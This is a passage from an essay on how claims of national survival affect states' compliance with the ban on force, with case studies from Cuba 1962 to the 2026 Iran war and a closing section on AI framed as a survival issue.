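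Routine also encourages obedience. Officials have too little time to keep reassessing the value of each treaty, so they follow the rule until someone produces convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. According to Chayes and Chayes, a bureaucrat who advocates an outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". An official who claims that the country's survival is at stake is trying to meet that burden. Once ministers accept the claim, the burden may shift to any diplomat or lawyer who objects, and the objector must then explain why the country should risk its independence to follow a rule.

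Managing a dispute also takes time. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of the ABM Treaty. The two governments argued about it for years, and Washington linked the issue to progress on later agreements, before Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The Americans could wait because the radar did not threaten the treaty's basic bargain. A's ministers think they have only months. Talks and inspections could still prevent the attack by showing them that B is further behind than they fear. But this would require changing their belief about the threat, which is easier before they have acted on it.

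### Legitimacy, habit and identity

Franck, who thought it absurd to make a state wait for a decisive first strike, also asked why states often obey rules that nobody enforces, even against their short-term interest. His answer in *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) is that states feel a pull to comply with rules they perceive as legitimate. He thinks this perception depends on whether a rule is clear, fairly made and equally applied, whether it carries recognized signs of authority, and whether it fits into a wider system of rules about making rules.

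Fear does not make Article 2(4) any less clear or weaken its pedigree. But a minister who thinks the ban on force fair in general can still find it unreasonable that A must wait to be subjugated. Judge Guillaume said something similar in 1996 about law as a whole. A's lawyers could also list wars that powerful states have fought with little penalty, which makes the rule look less evenly applied. In his 1970 article "Who Killed Article 2(4)?", Franck himself had already doubted that the rule still restrained states. On his theory, leaders who believe the survival claim are less likely to reject the rule than to exempt themselves from it while still expecting others to obey.

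The American lawyer Harold Koh, who later became the State Department's legal adviser, thought that both Franck and the Chayeses had overlooked how states come to adopt international rules as their own. *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) describes a repeated sequence in which governments and private groups clash over some conduct, they argue in courts or negotiations about what the rule means, and the answer becomes part of domestic law and practice. After enough rounds, officials follow the rule without asking whether it serves their interests.

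Chayes and Chayes give an example from the Reagan administration, which wanted a space-based missile defence while the ABM Treaty restricted testing. The Defense Department created a legal unit, nominally independent of the missile defence programme, to check every proposed test against intricate rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, and its review restrained the programme, but the American government had written the rules itself and kept them secret, so no Soviet lawyer had seen or approved them. Ney, who was the department's general counsel, explained in a speech that its lawyers also check whether proposed cyber operations comply with domestic and international law. In a country with similar procedures, a lawyer would review the plan to corrupt B's software.

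Obedience from habit ought to survive a scare better than obedience based on Guzman's calculations, because officials who never calculated whether to obey have no reason to change their behaviour when the result changes. But The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, objects that Koh never explains how officials acquire the habit. Without that explanation, it is hard to predict when they will lose it. An official who follows the rule because it saves effort may abandon it in an emergency, while one who has come to believe in it may resign rather than break it.

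Identity is a deeper reason for obeying rules than office procedure. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen argued that people often ask what someone like them should do in a given situation, rather than what they would gain. A minister who thinks that A does not bomb its neighbours in peacetime may reject the plan before anyone mentions its drawbacks.

However, a state's pride in upholding the law can also become a reason to break it. In December 1939 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, urged the cabinet to mine neutral Norway's waters and cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. He argued that Britain was fighting for the rule of law and the freedom of small nations, so the letter of the law should not obstruct it in a "supreme emergency". The cabinet held back until April 1940, partly because it worried about opinion in neutral countries. This concern for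 reputation did more to restrain the cabinet than Britain's view of itself as a defender of the law.

### What a survival threat does to the calculation

A simple formula shows which costs can still stop A once its leaders believe the claim. A strikes if

**p × r × L > q × W + R**

Here *p* is the chance that B's programme causes A a loss of size *L*, and *r* is the share of that chance that a strike would remove. The left side is the expected gain from striking. On the right, *q* is the chance that the strike leads to a war, and *W* is the loss A would suffer from that war. *R* is the loss A would suffer from being seen to break the law, including sanctions, cancelled agreements and lost trust.

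The numbers in the following three cases are invented. In all of them *p* is 0.4, *r* is 0.3, *W* is 1,000 and *R* is 5.

| Invented case | L | q | Expected gain | Expected war cost | War cost plus R | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 40 | 0.002 | 4.8 | 2 | 7 | Holds back |
| Survival at stake, war unlikely | 1,000 | 0.002 | 120 | 2 | 7 | Strikes |
| Survival at stake, war a serious risk | 1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 200 | 205 | Holds back |

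In the ordinary rivalry, the law keeps A from striking. The gain of 4.8 exceeds the expected loss from war, so A would strike if nobody minded the breach. Adding *R* raises the expected loss to 7, so A holds back.

When survival is at stake and war is unlikely, A strikes. Its reputation is worth as much as before, but *R* would have to exceed 118 to change the decision. When the chance of war rises to one in five, A holds back again, and would do so even if *R* were zero.

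More generally, *R* affects the choice only when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost of war by less than *R*. With *q* at 0.002, this means *L* must be between about 17 and 58, but A's advisers have put it at 1,000. The cost of breaking the law has not fallen, but it is now too small compared with the other costs to change the decision.

Fear of war can still restrain A because war also threatens its survival. Where *L* and *W* both equal 1,000, dividing everything by 1,000 leaves A comparing 0.12, the reduction in the danger from B, with *q*, the risk of war, plus 0.005 for the legal cost. The legal cost now has the same weight as half a percentage point of war risk, so leaders who could lose their country either way are in effect comparing two probabilities.

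Using a large but finite number for *L* at least allows a comparison. Some would object that nothing could make up for the loss of a country's existence, so *L* should be infinite. Any chance of that loss, however small, would then justify a strike. But if war could also end A's existence, there would be an infinite loss on each side and the formula would give no answer. With finite losses, the formula also implies a condition for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that states deter rivals' bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The threat is credible only if the state making it does not expect sabotage to start a ruinous war.

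The formula includes only A's losses, so the workers who would die at the power station affect the result only if A's leaders care about them or other governments would punish A for killing them.

### Decisions that bypass legal review

A's leaders can weigh *R* only if somebody tells them how large it is. Lawyers and diplomats usually do this, but leaders acting in secret or in haste tend to leave them out.

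After Egypt nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal in 1956, Prime Minister Anthony Eden told the British public that free passage was a matter of life and death. The Foreign Office's legal adviser, Gerald Fitzmaurice, thought using force would be unlawful. Anthony Nutting, a minister who resigned over the affair, recalled Eden complaining that lawyers were always against doing anything and ordering him to keep them out of it. Eden relied on a more sympathetic legal opinion from the Lord Chancellor, Lord Kilmuir. Britain, France and Israel then secretly agreed that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would intervene, supposedly to separate the armies.

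The invasion led to a run on the pound, and the United States refused to help until Britain agreed to withdraw. Eden accepted a ceasefire within days of the landings. By keeping the lawyers and most of the diplomats away, he had excluded the people most likely to warn him about the consequences of the breach.

Legal review can also continue while its content changes. Modirzadeh (2025) describes military lawyers' efforts to prepare for large-scale combat in what they regard as a "potentially existential war". They want to keep the law of armed conflict but interpret it to avoid placing what they consider unsustainable limits on commanders, and they value speed and the institution's own discretion more than outside scrutiny. Because this body of law covers how armies fight, the example is only indirect evidence about decisions to start a war, but it suggests that lawyers can adapt to a survival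 claim years before anyone makes one in a crisis.

Even when secrecy excludes most officials, those who remain sometimes object. After September 2001 President Bush authorized the National Security Agency to collect communications without court warrants, and at first only one lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel knew of the programme. In March 2004 that lawyer's successors concluded that part of it had no legal basis, and James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify it. Bush renewed it anyway, then agreed to changes when Comey and the director of the FBI, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. This supports Koh's view that habit and conviction can restrain a government from within. But the dispute was about domestic law, the programme had already run for more than two years, and the officials had time to object while it could still be changed, which would not be possible after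 an explosion at a power station.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

The formula also assumes that A's leaders compare average outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people facing losses often do not. In a 1979 paper, they asked 95 people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has the larger expected loss (3,200), but 92 per cent preferred it.

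A's cabinet might face a similar choice if B offered a settlement that left A safe but permanently weaker. The settlement would be a certain loss, while a strike might either avoid any loss or start a war. Leaders who think like Kahneman and Tversky's respondents could choose the strike even when the formula favours the settlement.

Japan's leaders reasoned similarly in September 1941, after an American embargo had cut off most of their oil. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, compared the country to a patient who would slowly decline without surgery but might be saved by a dangerous operation. Three months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Nagano's comparison fits the experiment, but Japan's leaders may also have misjudged how the United States would respond.

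In the same 1979 paper, however, 83 per cent of respondents accepted a certain loss of 5 rather than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, much as people buy insurance. A government could likewise accept a modest loss to avoid a small chance of catastrophic war. Its choice depends partly on which loss its leaders regard as certain. A securitizing move, with its point of no return, presents the loss of independence as certain unless they act, which encourages them to gamble. But the respondents were choosing between imaginary sums of money, so the experiments suggest a tendency and do not show how strongly it would affect a cabinet.

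### When the forecast is doubtful

A's figure for *p* comes from its advisers, who may be wrong. In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap", expecting the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate, based largely on satellite photographs, put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25.

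Such doubt would change the decision in an ordinary rivalry, but it matters much less once *L* is 1,000. When war is unlikely, A strikes as long as *p* is above about 0.023, so A would still strike if the advisers' figure of 0.4 were seventeen times too high. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly took this reasoning further in November 2001, saying that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

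A government that reasons this way has little need for better evidence, since almost any estimate of the danger justifies action. It could also find several such dangers at once. The legal requirement of imminence guards against this reasoning, and it is most useful when leaders are most tempted to ignore it.

When war is a serious risk, the estimate of *p* matters again. Suppose *q* is 0.1, so that the total loss from striking is 105. A strikes if *p* is 0.4, but holds back if a second team of analysts lowers it to 0.3, because the expected gain falls from 120 to 90. Spending a few weeks checking the forecast could therefore determine whether there is a war.

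### Whether breaking the law makes war more likely

So far *R* has stood for everything A loses by breaking the law, which is probably too simple. If breaking the law also makes war more likely or the strike less effective, it affects *q* and *r*, which matter much more than *R* when survival is at stake.

Chayes and Chayes give a reason to expect a higher *q*. Without the ABM Treaty, they argue, a Soviet missile defence would have worried the United States and led to some limited military or political response. The same system built in violation of the treaty would have caused a hostile reaction "across the board" and damaged cooperation for a long time. If illegality has the same effect on B, *q* rises, and even a small rise can stop A. An increase from 0.10 to 0.13 is enough, because it adds 30 to the expected loss from war, six times the value of *R*.

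Allies can change *r*, because some will not help with an unlawful attack. Turkey's constitution ties the use of foreign troops on its territory to international legitimacy, and before parliament's vote in March 2003, President Ahmet Necdet Sezer said parliament should wait for a Security Council decision. If losing such help cut *r* from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected gain would fall from 120 to 80 and, with *q* at 0.1, A would hold back.

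This argument corrects the formula's most misleading feature, but the evidence for it is uneven. The ABM example is a thought experiment about a treaty the two rivals had negotiated. B would be angry about the explosion whatever the lawyers said, and its generals would look first at the damage and at what A might hit next. Legality probably matters more to allies, who have not suffered the attack and can choose whether to be involved. Even with allies, its effect is limited. Turkish public opinion was strongly against the war in any case, and losing the northern route did not stop the invasion. The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of legal advice helping to steer leaders towards a milder measure.

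How much illegality affects A's decision also depends on how likely its leaders already think war is. If they put the chance at 0.002, illegality would have to raise it to at least 0.115 before they held back, which is a lot to expect from a legal judgment. If they already think war quite possible, an increase of a few percentage points could be enough to stop them. An adviser who wants to prevent the strike would therefore have to explain to the cabinet which allies would refuse to help and why B would be more likely to fight back, because telling ministers just that the strike is unlawful would add only *R*.

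## Survival claims and the use of force: Cuba, Osirak and Iran

Abram Chayes, co-author of *On Compliance*, was the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The experience convinced him that law can guide a government even when it fears nuclear war. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who also advised President John F. Kennedy during the crisis, thought law does not apply to such moments. Notes and tape recordings of Kennedy's meetings survive, so historians can check both men's claims against what his advisers said at the time.

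The same four questions apply to that crisis and to later attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran. Who claimed that something's survival was at stake? Who accepted the claim? Which rule did the government bend or break? Did legal considerations change what it chose to do, or the consequences it faced?

### The choice of a quarantine

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites being built in Cuba for Soviet nuclear missiles. Kennedy and his advisers spent most of a week secretly debating whether to bomb the sites, invade the island, or use the navy to stop more weapons from arriving. Kennedy chose to use the navy and announced his decision on television on 22 October.

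Kennedy called the missiles a threat to the peace and security of all the Americas, but did not say that the United States would cease to exist if they stayed. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told Kennedy's advisory group on the first day that he thought the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all. Much of the danger to the country's survival came from the war that a bad response might start.

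Kennedy's advisers were the first audience. He briefed congressional leaders shortly before the broadcast, and several wanted an invasion instead. The next day the Council of the Organization of American States (OAS), which brings together the United States and Latin American countries, recommended that its members take measures against the missiles, including armed force. Nineteen governments voted in favour. Uruguay's delegate abstained because he had no instructions, and voted yes a day later.

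Kennedy called the measure a quarantine, though "blockade" was the obvious name. The US Department of Justice (1961) had advised in a memorandum on Cuba that a blockade is a belligerent act, ordinarily justified only in a state of war. The quarantine stopped offensive weapons but let food and fuel through, and the historian Colman recounts that officials maintained it fell short of a traditional belligerent blockade.

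Even after calling its blockade of Cuba a "quarantine," the United States needed a legal basis for stopping other countries' ships at sea. The State Department decided against claiming self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, because it would have had to call the missiles an armed attack, and the Soviet Union could have said the same about American missiles in Turkey. It relied instead on the Charter's provisions for regional organizations such as the OAS. Article 53 forbids these organizations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization, which the Soviet Union could veto. American lawyers argued that the quarantine was not enforcement action because the OAS had only recommended measures, and that the Council had in any case let it go ahead.

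This was a strained reading of the law. The French political thinker Aron, in *Raymond Aron's "International Law"*, found precedents in the blockades that great powers had once imposed on small ones for defaulting on debts, but he doubted that the UN Charter allowed it.

### Chayes against Acheson

In April 1963 Acheson told the American Society of International Law that the quarantine was not a legal issue and that "the survival of states is not a matter of law." He said that the Soviet Union had challenged the power and prestige of the United States, and that he could not believe any legal principle required the country to accept the destruction of its way of life.

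Chayes gave his fullest answer in a 1974 book on the crisis. He argued that law had constrained what the government would do, given it a way to justify its action, and provided organization, meaning the bodies and procedures through which it could act.

The evidence for constraint is mixed. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, opposed a surprise air strike because it would resemble Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. His objection was as much about morality and identity as about law. On 19 October two lawyers addressed the group. Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department thought that self-defence would justify American action. Leonard Meeker, Chayes's deputy, disagreed because there had been no armed attack, but he suggested that OAS approval could support a "defensive quarantine". An adviser who wanted an air strike, as Acheson did, could therefore have used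 Katzenbach's argument to defend it.

There were also strong military reasons for the quarantine. On 21 October an air force general told Kennedy that an air strike was not certain to destroy every missile. Kennedy also feared that the Soviet Union would retaliate against West Berlin. Starting with a quarantine gave both sides time to negotiate, and Kennedy could still bomb the sites later. These reasons would have favoured the quarantine even if nobody had mentioned the Charter.

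Law had more influence on how the government carried out its decision. The government limited the quarantine to weapons, sought the OAS vote before the navy stopped any ships, and prepared a public legal case. Colman quotes Chayes's hope of winning "world support". Robert Kennedy later wrote that the vote turned the United States from an outlaw into a country acting lawfully with twenty allies. But the president had announced the quarantine the day before the OAS met, and he probably would not have abandoned it if he had lost the vote.

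The records therefore support Chayes on justification and organization, but give him only limited support on constraint. Soon after the crisis, he himself said that legal counsel had shaped the response without determining the outcome. Acheson's view describes the deliberations poorly, since Kennedy's advisers took time to count OAS votes despite the great danger that week.

It is harder to dismiss as a prediction of what leaders will do once milder options have failed. By 27 October the Soviet missiles in Cuba were close to ready, and American forces were preparing for an air strike and an invasion. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles, after Kennedy had promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Nobody knows whether a legal objection would have influenced American decisions the following week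 if Khrushchev had refused.

MacChesney (1963), in *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense*, took a position between the two men. He thought the quarantine was lawful self-defence. He argued that states that feel their survival is threatened will react whether or not the law allows it, so a Charter that forbids the reaction only places it outside or above the law. He therefore read self-defence broadly enough to cover moderate measures. But this keeps frightened governments within the law by loosening its limits, and other governments can use the same broad reading to justify measures that are not moderate.

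### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said Iraq meant to use the reactor to make atomic bombs and that Israel was the target. Begin compared the danger to the Holocaust. Yehuda Blum, the Israeli ambassador, told the Security Council the raid was an act of self-preservation and an exercise of the right of self-defence under Article 51.

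The government also said it could not wait, because the reactor was due to start up within months and bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The claim therefore had a point of no return, even though an Iraqi bomb was probably still years away.

The Israeli cabinet accepted the argument, although the heads of the Mossad and military intelligence had opposed the raid. Other governments did not accept the argument. In Resolution 487, adopted unanimously on 19 June, the Security Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council also declared that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection, but it imposed no sanctions.

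The United States voted for the resolution. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes the American position that having the military capacity "to injure or even to destroy another State" is not a sufficient basis for defensive force. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, gave the Council a narrower reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. By that reasoning, Israel might have been entitled to bomb the reactor once it had exhausted them.

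Legal considerations do not seem to have changed Israel's decision, and the penalty was small. The United States suspended deliveries of fighter aircraft and resumed them in August. Iraq moved its weapons work into secret facilities, and historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or gave Saddam Hussein a stronger reason to build one.

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria and did not admit it until 2018. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, and the Security Council took no action. Israel faced even milder consequences for this raid than for Osirak, partly because until then it had made no public claim for others to accept or reject.

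### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and senior nuclear personnel on 13 June 2025. Four days later it explained the attack to the Security Council in terms that closely matched the plot described by the Copenhagen School. Danon and Sa'ar (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, called Iran's nuclear and missile programmes an "existential and imminent threat" and the attack a last resort. Danon was Israel's UN ambassador, and Sa'ar, who wrote the main text, was foreign minister.

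As evidence, Sa'ar said that Iran was producing highly enriched uranium and, according to Israeli intelligence, had accelerated secret work on a weapon. The governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had just found Iran in breach of its obligations. Sa'ar also said that Iran planned to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years, and that its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had recently called Israel a tumour that would be eradicated.

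Much of this concerned what Iran might do once it had a bomb. Sa'ar connected it to the present by writing that Israel had acted in "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting one. A defender's last chance to act can come before an attack is imminent. Sa'ar used the survival claim to support a legal argument rather than replace one. He also wrote that missile and proxy attacks were imminent, that an armed conflict was already under way, and that Israel was complying fully with international law.

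On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025) justified this as collective self-defence of Israel and as a way to advance "vital United States interests". The word "existential" appears once, describing a threat to American interests in the region. This is an odd use of the word, since a country can survive serious damage to its interests in a region. The Americans discussed destruction as a serious possibility only for Israel.

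Iran rejected both claims. It called the American argument legally unfounded and the bombing an act of aggression in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025). According to The New Region, Iran also asked the secretary-general to report on violations of Resolution 487, in which the Council condemned the Osirak raid. Britain did not say whether the bombing was legal. It told the Council that it had not taken part, that Iran's programme was a serious threat, and that the United States had acted to "alleviate" that threat.

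### The war that began in February 2026

Fighting stopped on 24 June 2025, and American officials later held new talks with Iran through Omani mediators. Another round was due when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. They killed Khamenei and struck targets across Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that hosted American bases.

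Israel again claimed that its survival was at stake. According to Daily Alert's *Israel to UN*, Danon told the Council that the two allies had acted to stop an existential threat "before it became irreversible". Meletis (2026) reports in *The attack on Iran at the UN* that Israel argued in its letter of 10 March that Iran's capabilities would soon have advanced so far that Israel could no longer defend itself.

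American officials described their own country's stake in more ordinary terms. The White House (2026) told Congress on 2 March that the threat had become "untenable" and listed the protection of American forces, the homeland, allies and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A government can want to keep a shipping lane open without believing that its country's survival is at stake. Eight days later the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) gave the Security Council much the same list. In that letter Michael Waltz, the American ambassador, accused Iran of waging a "war of annihilation" against Israel, not the United States.

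The argument about timing changed as the war went on. President Donald Trump said that Iran had been about to attack first. Waltz asked the Council to judge the threat's imminence in light of Iran's conduct since 1979. On 21 April the US State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, stopped relying on imminence. He argued in the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025, so they did not have to show that a new attack was coming.

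This argument has some scholarly support. Yoram Dinstein, who thought that Article 51 ruled out preventive force, also wrote that a state fighting a war of self-defence may continue until its enemy is no longer a military menace. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) quotes the law professor Geoffrey Corn, who argued in 2023 that imminence does not matter if the two countries are already at war.

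Finucane replies in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) that the existence of a conflict does not settle who was entitled to start or resume it. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. Trump had also announced the "Official END" of the June war. Finucane's objection is convincing, because on Rubinstein's reasoning a state could observe a ceasefire for eight months and then attack without facing any of the tests that apply to a first strike. If a government can call every attack a continuation of an earlier conflict, it does not need to claim that its survival is at stake.

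Rubinstein did return to survival, however, writing that an Iranian bomb would endanger the "very existence" of Israel. In a footnote he argued that a state need not wait until an openly hostile enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, since the last effective chance to stop that enemy may come before it has the weapon. This argument is very hard to reconcile with the American position on Osirak in 1981 and fits Begin's much better.

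### How lawyers and governments responded

Most international lawyers who commented on the 2026 attack considered it illegal. Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), signed by more than a hundred international lawyers based in the United States, called it a clear violation of the UN Charter. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli legal scholars, had defended the June 2025 campaign as part of a response to continuing attacks by Iran's allies, but they also thought the 2026 attack was hard to justify. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they found their earlier argument weaker after the 2025 ceasefires and the damage to Iran's nuclear programme.

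Governments were divided over the attack. Russia, China and Pakistan condemned it, and Spain rejected it as unilateral military action. The Norwegian foreign minister, quoted in the Morning Star, said that a preventive strike without an imminent threat does not comply with international law. UN secretary-general António Guterres condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) records that Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part and avoided the legal question. Canada and Australia supported the aim of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

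The Security Council could agree more easily on Iran's subsequent attacks on Gulf states and Jordan, and adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* on them on 11 March. The United States would have vetoed any resolution against itself.

Shany and Cohen see two possible justifications in the mild Western reactions. One is that an act can be illegal but legitimate, as an independent international commission concluded about NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo in 1999. The other is a right of self-preservation that the ordinary rules cannot take away. They argue that the Security Council had failed for decades to deal with a state committed to destroying Israel, and that the law then required Israel to wait until an attack was imminent. MacChesney had made a similar argument about Cuba. CISAC's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to the two scholars, calls the war one of aggression and says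 a consensus of experts agrees.

The statements that Shany and Cohen quote give little support to a right of self-preservation. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that classifying the attack under international law would have little effect and that this was not the time to lecture allies. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with the norms, but called it justified for global security. The Dutch foreign minister said that law was not the only framework and mentioned the "murderous nature" of the Iranian regime. They talked about Iran's record and shared aims, and none said that danger to Israel's existence had released it from the Charter. They also had reason not to criticize the operation, since Trump was threatening to punish Spain for doing so.

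The law still had some effect on allied support for the war. Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal, according to Finucane. European leaders later refused to join the war effort when Trump asked for help in reopening the Strait of Hormuz. The Strait's closure and the risk to their own forces would have made them cautious anyway, so it is difficult to say how much the law contributed.

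The director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat to the United States. A president might have wanted his acceptance, but his refusal came more than two weeks after the bombing began. Rubinstein published the government's fullest legal argument after more than seven weeks of war, days before a deadline for Trump to obtain approval from Congress (Lewis and Zengerle, 2026, *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over decades*). In 1962, by contrast, Meeker outlined his argument before Kennedy made his choice. American lawyers may have advised Trump in private before February 2026, but no public evidence shows that their advice affected the decision.

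The absence of an imminent threat may have mattered more in an earlier crisis with Iran. Leys notes that after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, critics argued mainly that no attack had been imminent. The first Trump administration then chose not to answer Iran's missile strike on American bases in Iraq. Leys admits nobody can tell how much the legal argument contributed to this decision. Iran's missiles had killed no Americans, which made restraint much easier.

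### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026, eight weeks before the attack on Iran, American forces raided the Venezuelan capital, captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him out of the country. Dozens of people died, and Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela until a new government was in place. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026), a strongly critical account, reports that American officials presented the raid as law enforcement against a government that protected drug traffickers.

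Drug trafficking kills many Americans, and a government can describe it as a security threat. But arresting a foreign president on criminal charges is not a way to ensure the country's survival, and the officials did not need it to be. They treated the operation as a large police action. This is closer to Didier Bigo's account of security, in which officials extend familiar methods to new targets, than to Carl Schmitt's exception.

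The administration reportedly relied on a 1989 memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, which held that the Constitution does not oblige the president to comply with the UN Charter. Even if this is correct under American law, it does not change the United States' obligations to Venezuela. Sending soldiers into a capital to seize its president is a use of force under Article 2(4), whatever the attacker calls it. The raid rested at best on a strained reading of the law, and many lawyers would call it an open breach.

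The raid met little resistance at the United Nations. The Security Council held an emergency meeting, but no member proposed a resolution. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that many European members criticized the raid softly or not at all, and that Guterres was less direct than he later was over Iran.

Finucane thinks the success in Caracas encouraged Trump to attack Iran. Trump repeatedly mentioned Venezuela when he talked about the war, and asked an interviewer how he liked "the performance". If Finucane is right, confidence from an easy victory contributed to a much larger use of force, and fear for national survival had little to do with the American decision. But Trump's remarks are not enough to establish his motive, because he made them after the decision and Israel had its own reasons to press for an attack.

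### How much a survival claim explains

The Caracas raid shows that governments can use force unlawfully without claiming that their survival is at stake. The American role in the war on Iran is weaker evidence of this, because the United States was helping an ally that did make that claim.

Israel's longer history with Iran shows that a survival claim is not enough to produce an open attack either. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had long called an Iranian bomb a threat to Israel's existence. In September 2012 he held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line on it. Israel sabotaged Iran's programme and killed some of its scientists, but did not openly bomb its nuclear sites until June 2025.

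In the meantime, an attack had become less risky for Israel. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran counted on to retaliate, and had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024. It also had an American president who was willing to join in. The danger from Iran had changed too, because its stock of highly enriched uranium had grown, but Netanyahu still described that danger in much the same way. In terms of the earlier formula, the timing of the attack matched changes in the chance of a ruinous war more closely than changes in the survival claim.

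The claim probably did affect how much risk Israel would accept and how it argued its case. A cabinet that saw Iran as an ordinary rival would have had little reason to attack a country with hundreds of missiles that could reach Israeli cities. Israel also argued in 1981, 2025 and 2026 that it had a last chance to act, which makes sense only if the loss from missing that chance would be too great to repair.

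These cases cannot show how often survival claims lead to breaches, because in each one a government used force or threatened to. A fair test would also include governments that felt the same fear but held back. In the early 1960s, for example, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against it shortly before China's first test in 1964.

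The cases are also not independent. The same two governments carried out most of the attacks, Iran cited the Council's verdict on Osirak, and Rubinstein treated the 2026 war as a continuation of the 2025 war.

The evidence is also uneven. Letters to the Security Council show which justifications a government expected to work abroad, but it may have written them after deciding for other reasons. For 1962, there are recordings of the president and his advisers deciding what to do. Cuba is the case in which law most clearly shaped the measure a government chose, but it is also the only one with so full a record. When the archives on Iran open, historians may find that a lawyer influenced those meetings as Meeker did in 1962, or that no lawyers were invited.

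## AI described as a matter of national survival

The *national-survival frame* is the claim that a rival's progress in AI threatens the existence or independence of one's own state. Advisers make this claim if, for example, they tell ministers that a rival's software will soon end the country's independence. In the rivalry over AI, mainly between the United States and China, many speakers sound as if they are making it, but few do. A warning that the rival may take the lead is not such a claim, and it does not meet Wæver's test for a security problem. A country that falls behind in AI may lose markets, military superiority or influence over technical standards, but most states are already behind and are still independent.

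The difference also affects how much a government will risk, because the consequences of breaking the law can still deter leaders who fear only losing their lead.

### A lost lead or a lost country

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an early and unusually clear statement of the national-survival frame in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length online essay published in June 2024. He had worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him that spring. He predicted that AI systems could do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and would soon lead to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human. He expected whoever led in developing it to gain a decisive military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He wanted the American government to run the effort to build superintelligence itself and protect it from Chinese spies.

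Aschenbrenner's essay follows the plot that the Copenhagen School describes, with a mortal threat, a deadline and a way out. Its referent object, the "free world", is larger than a state, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, still class the essay as national securitization because Aschenbrenner casts the United States as the free world's representative. He held no office, so he could only try to convince people who did. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across most tasks.

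Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how AI companies shifted over two years from promising to benefit humanity to warning about China. She thinks some firms did this to avoid unwelcome regulation or attract government support, but she also finds a sincere belief in a winner-take-all race in the early writings of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She quotes Altman's warning that if China led in AI, it would force foreign companies to share user data and might build new cyberweapons. Those outcomes would mean a serious loss of control, but the United States would survive them.

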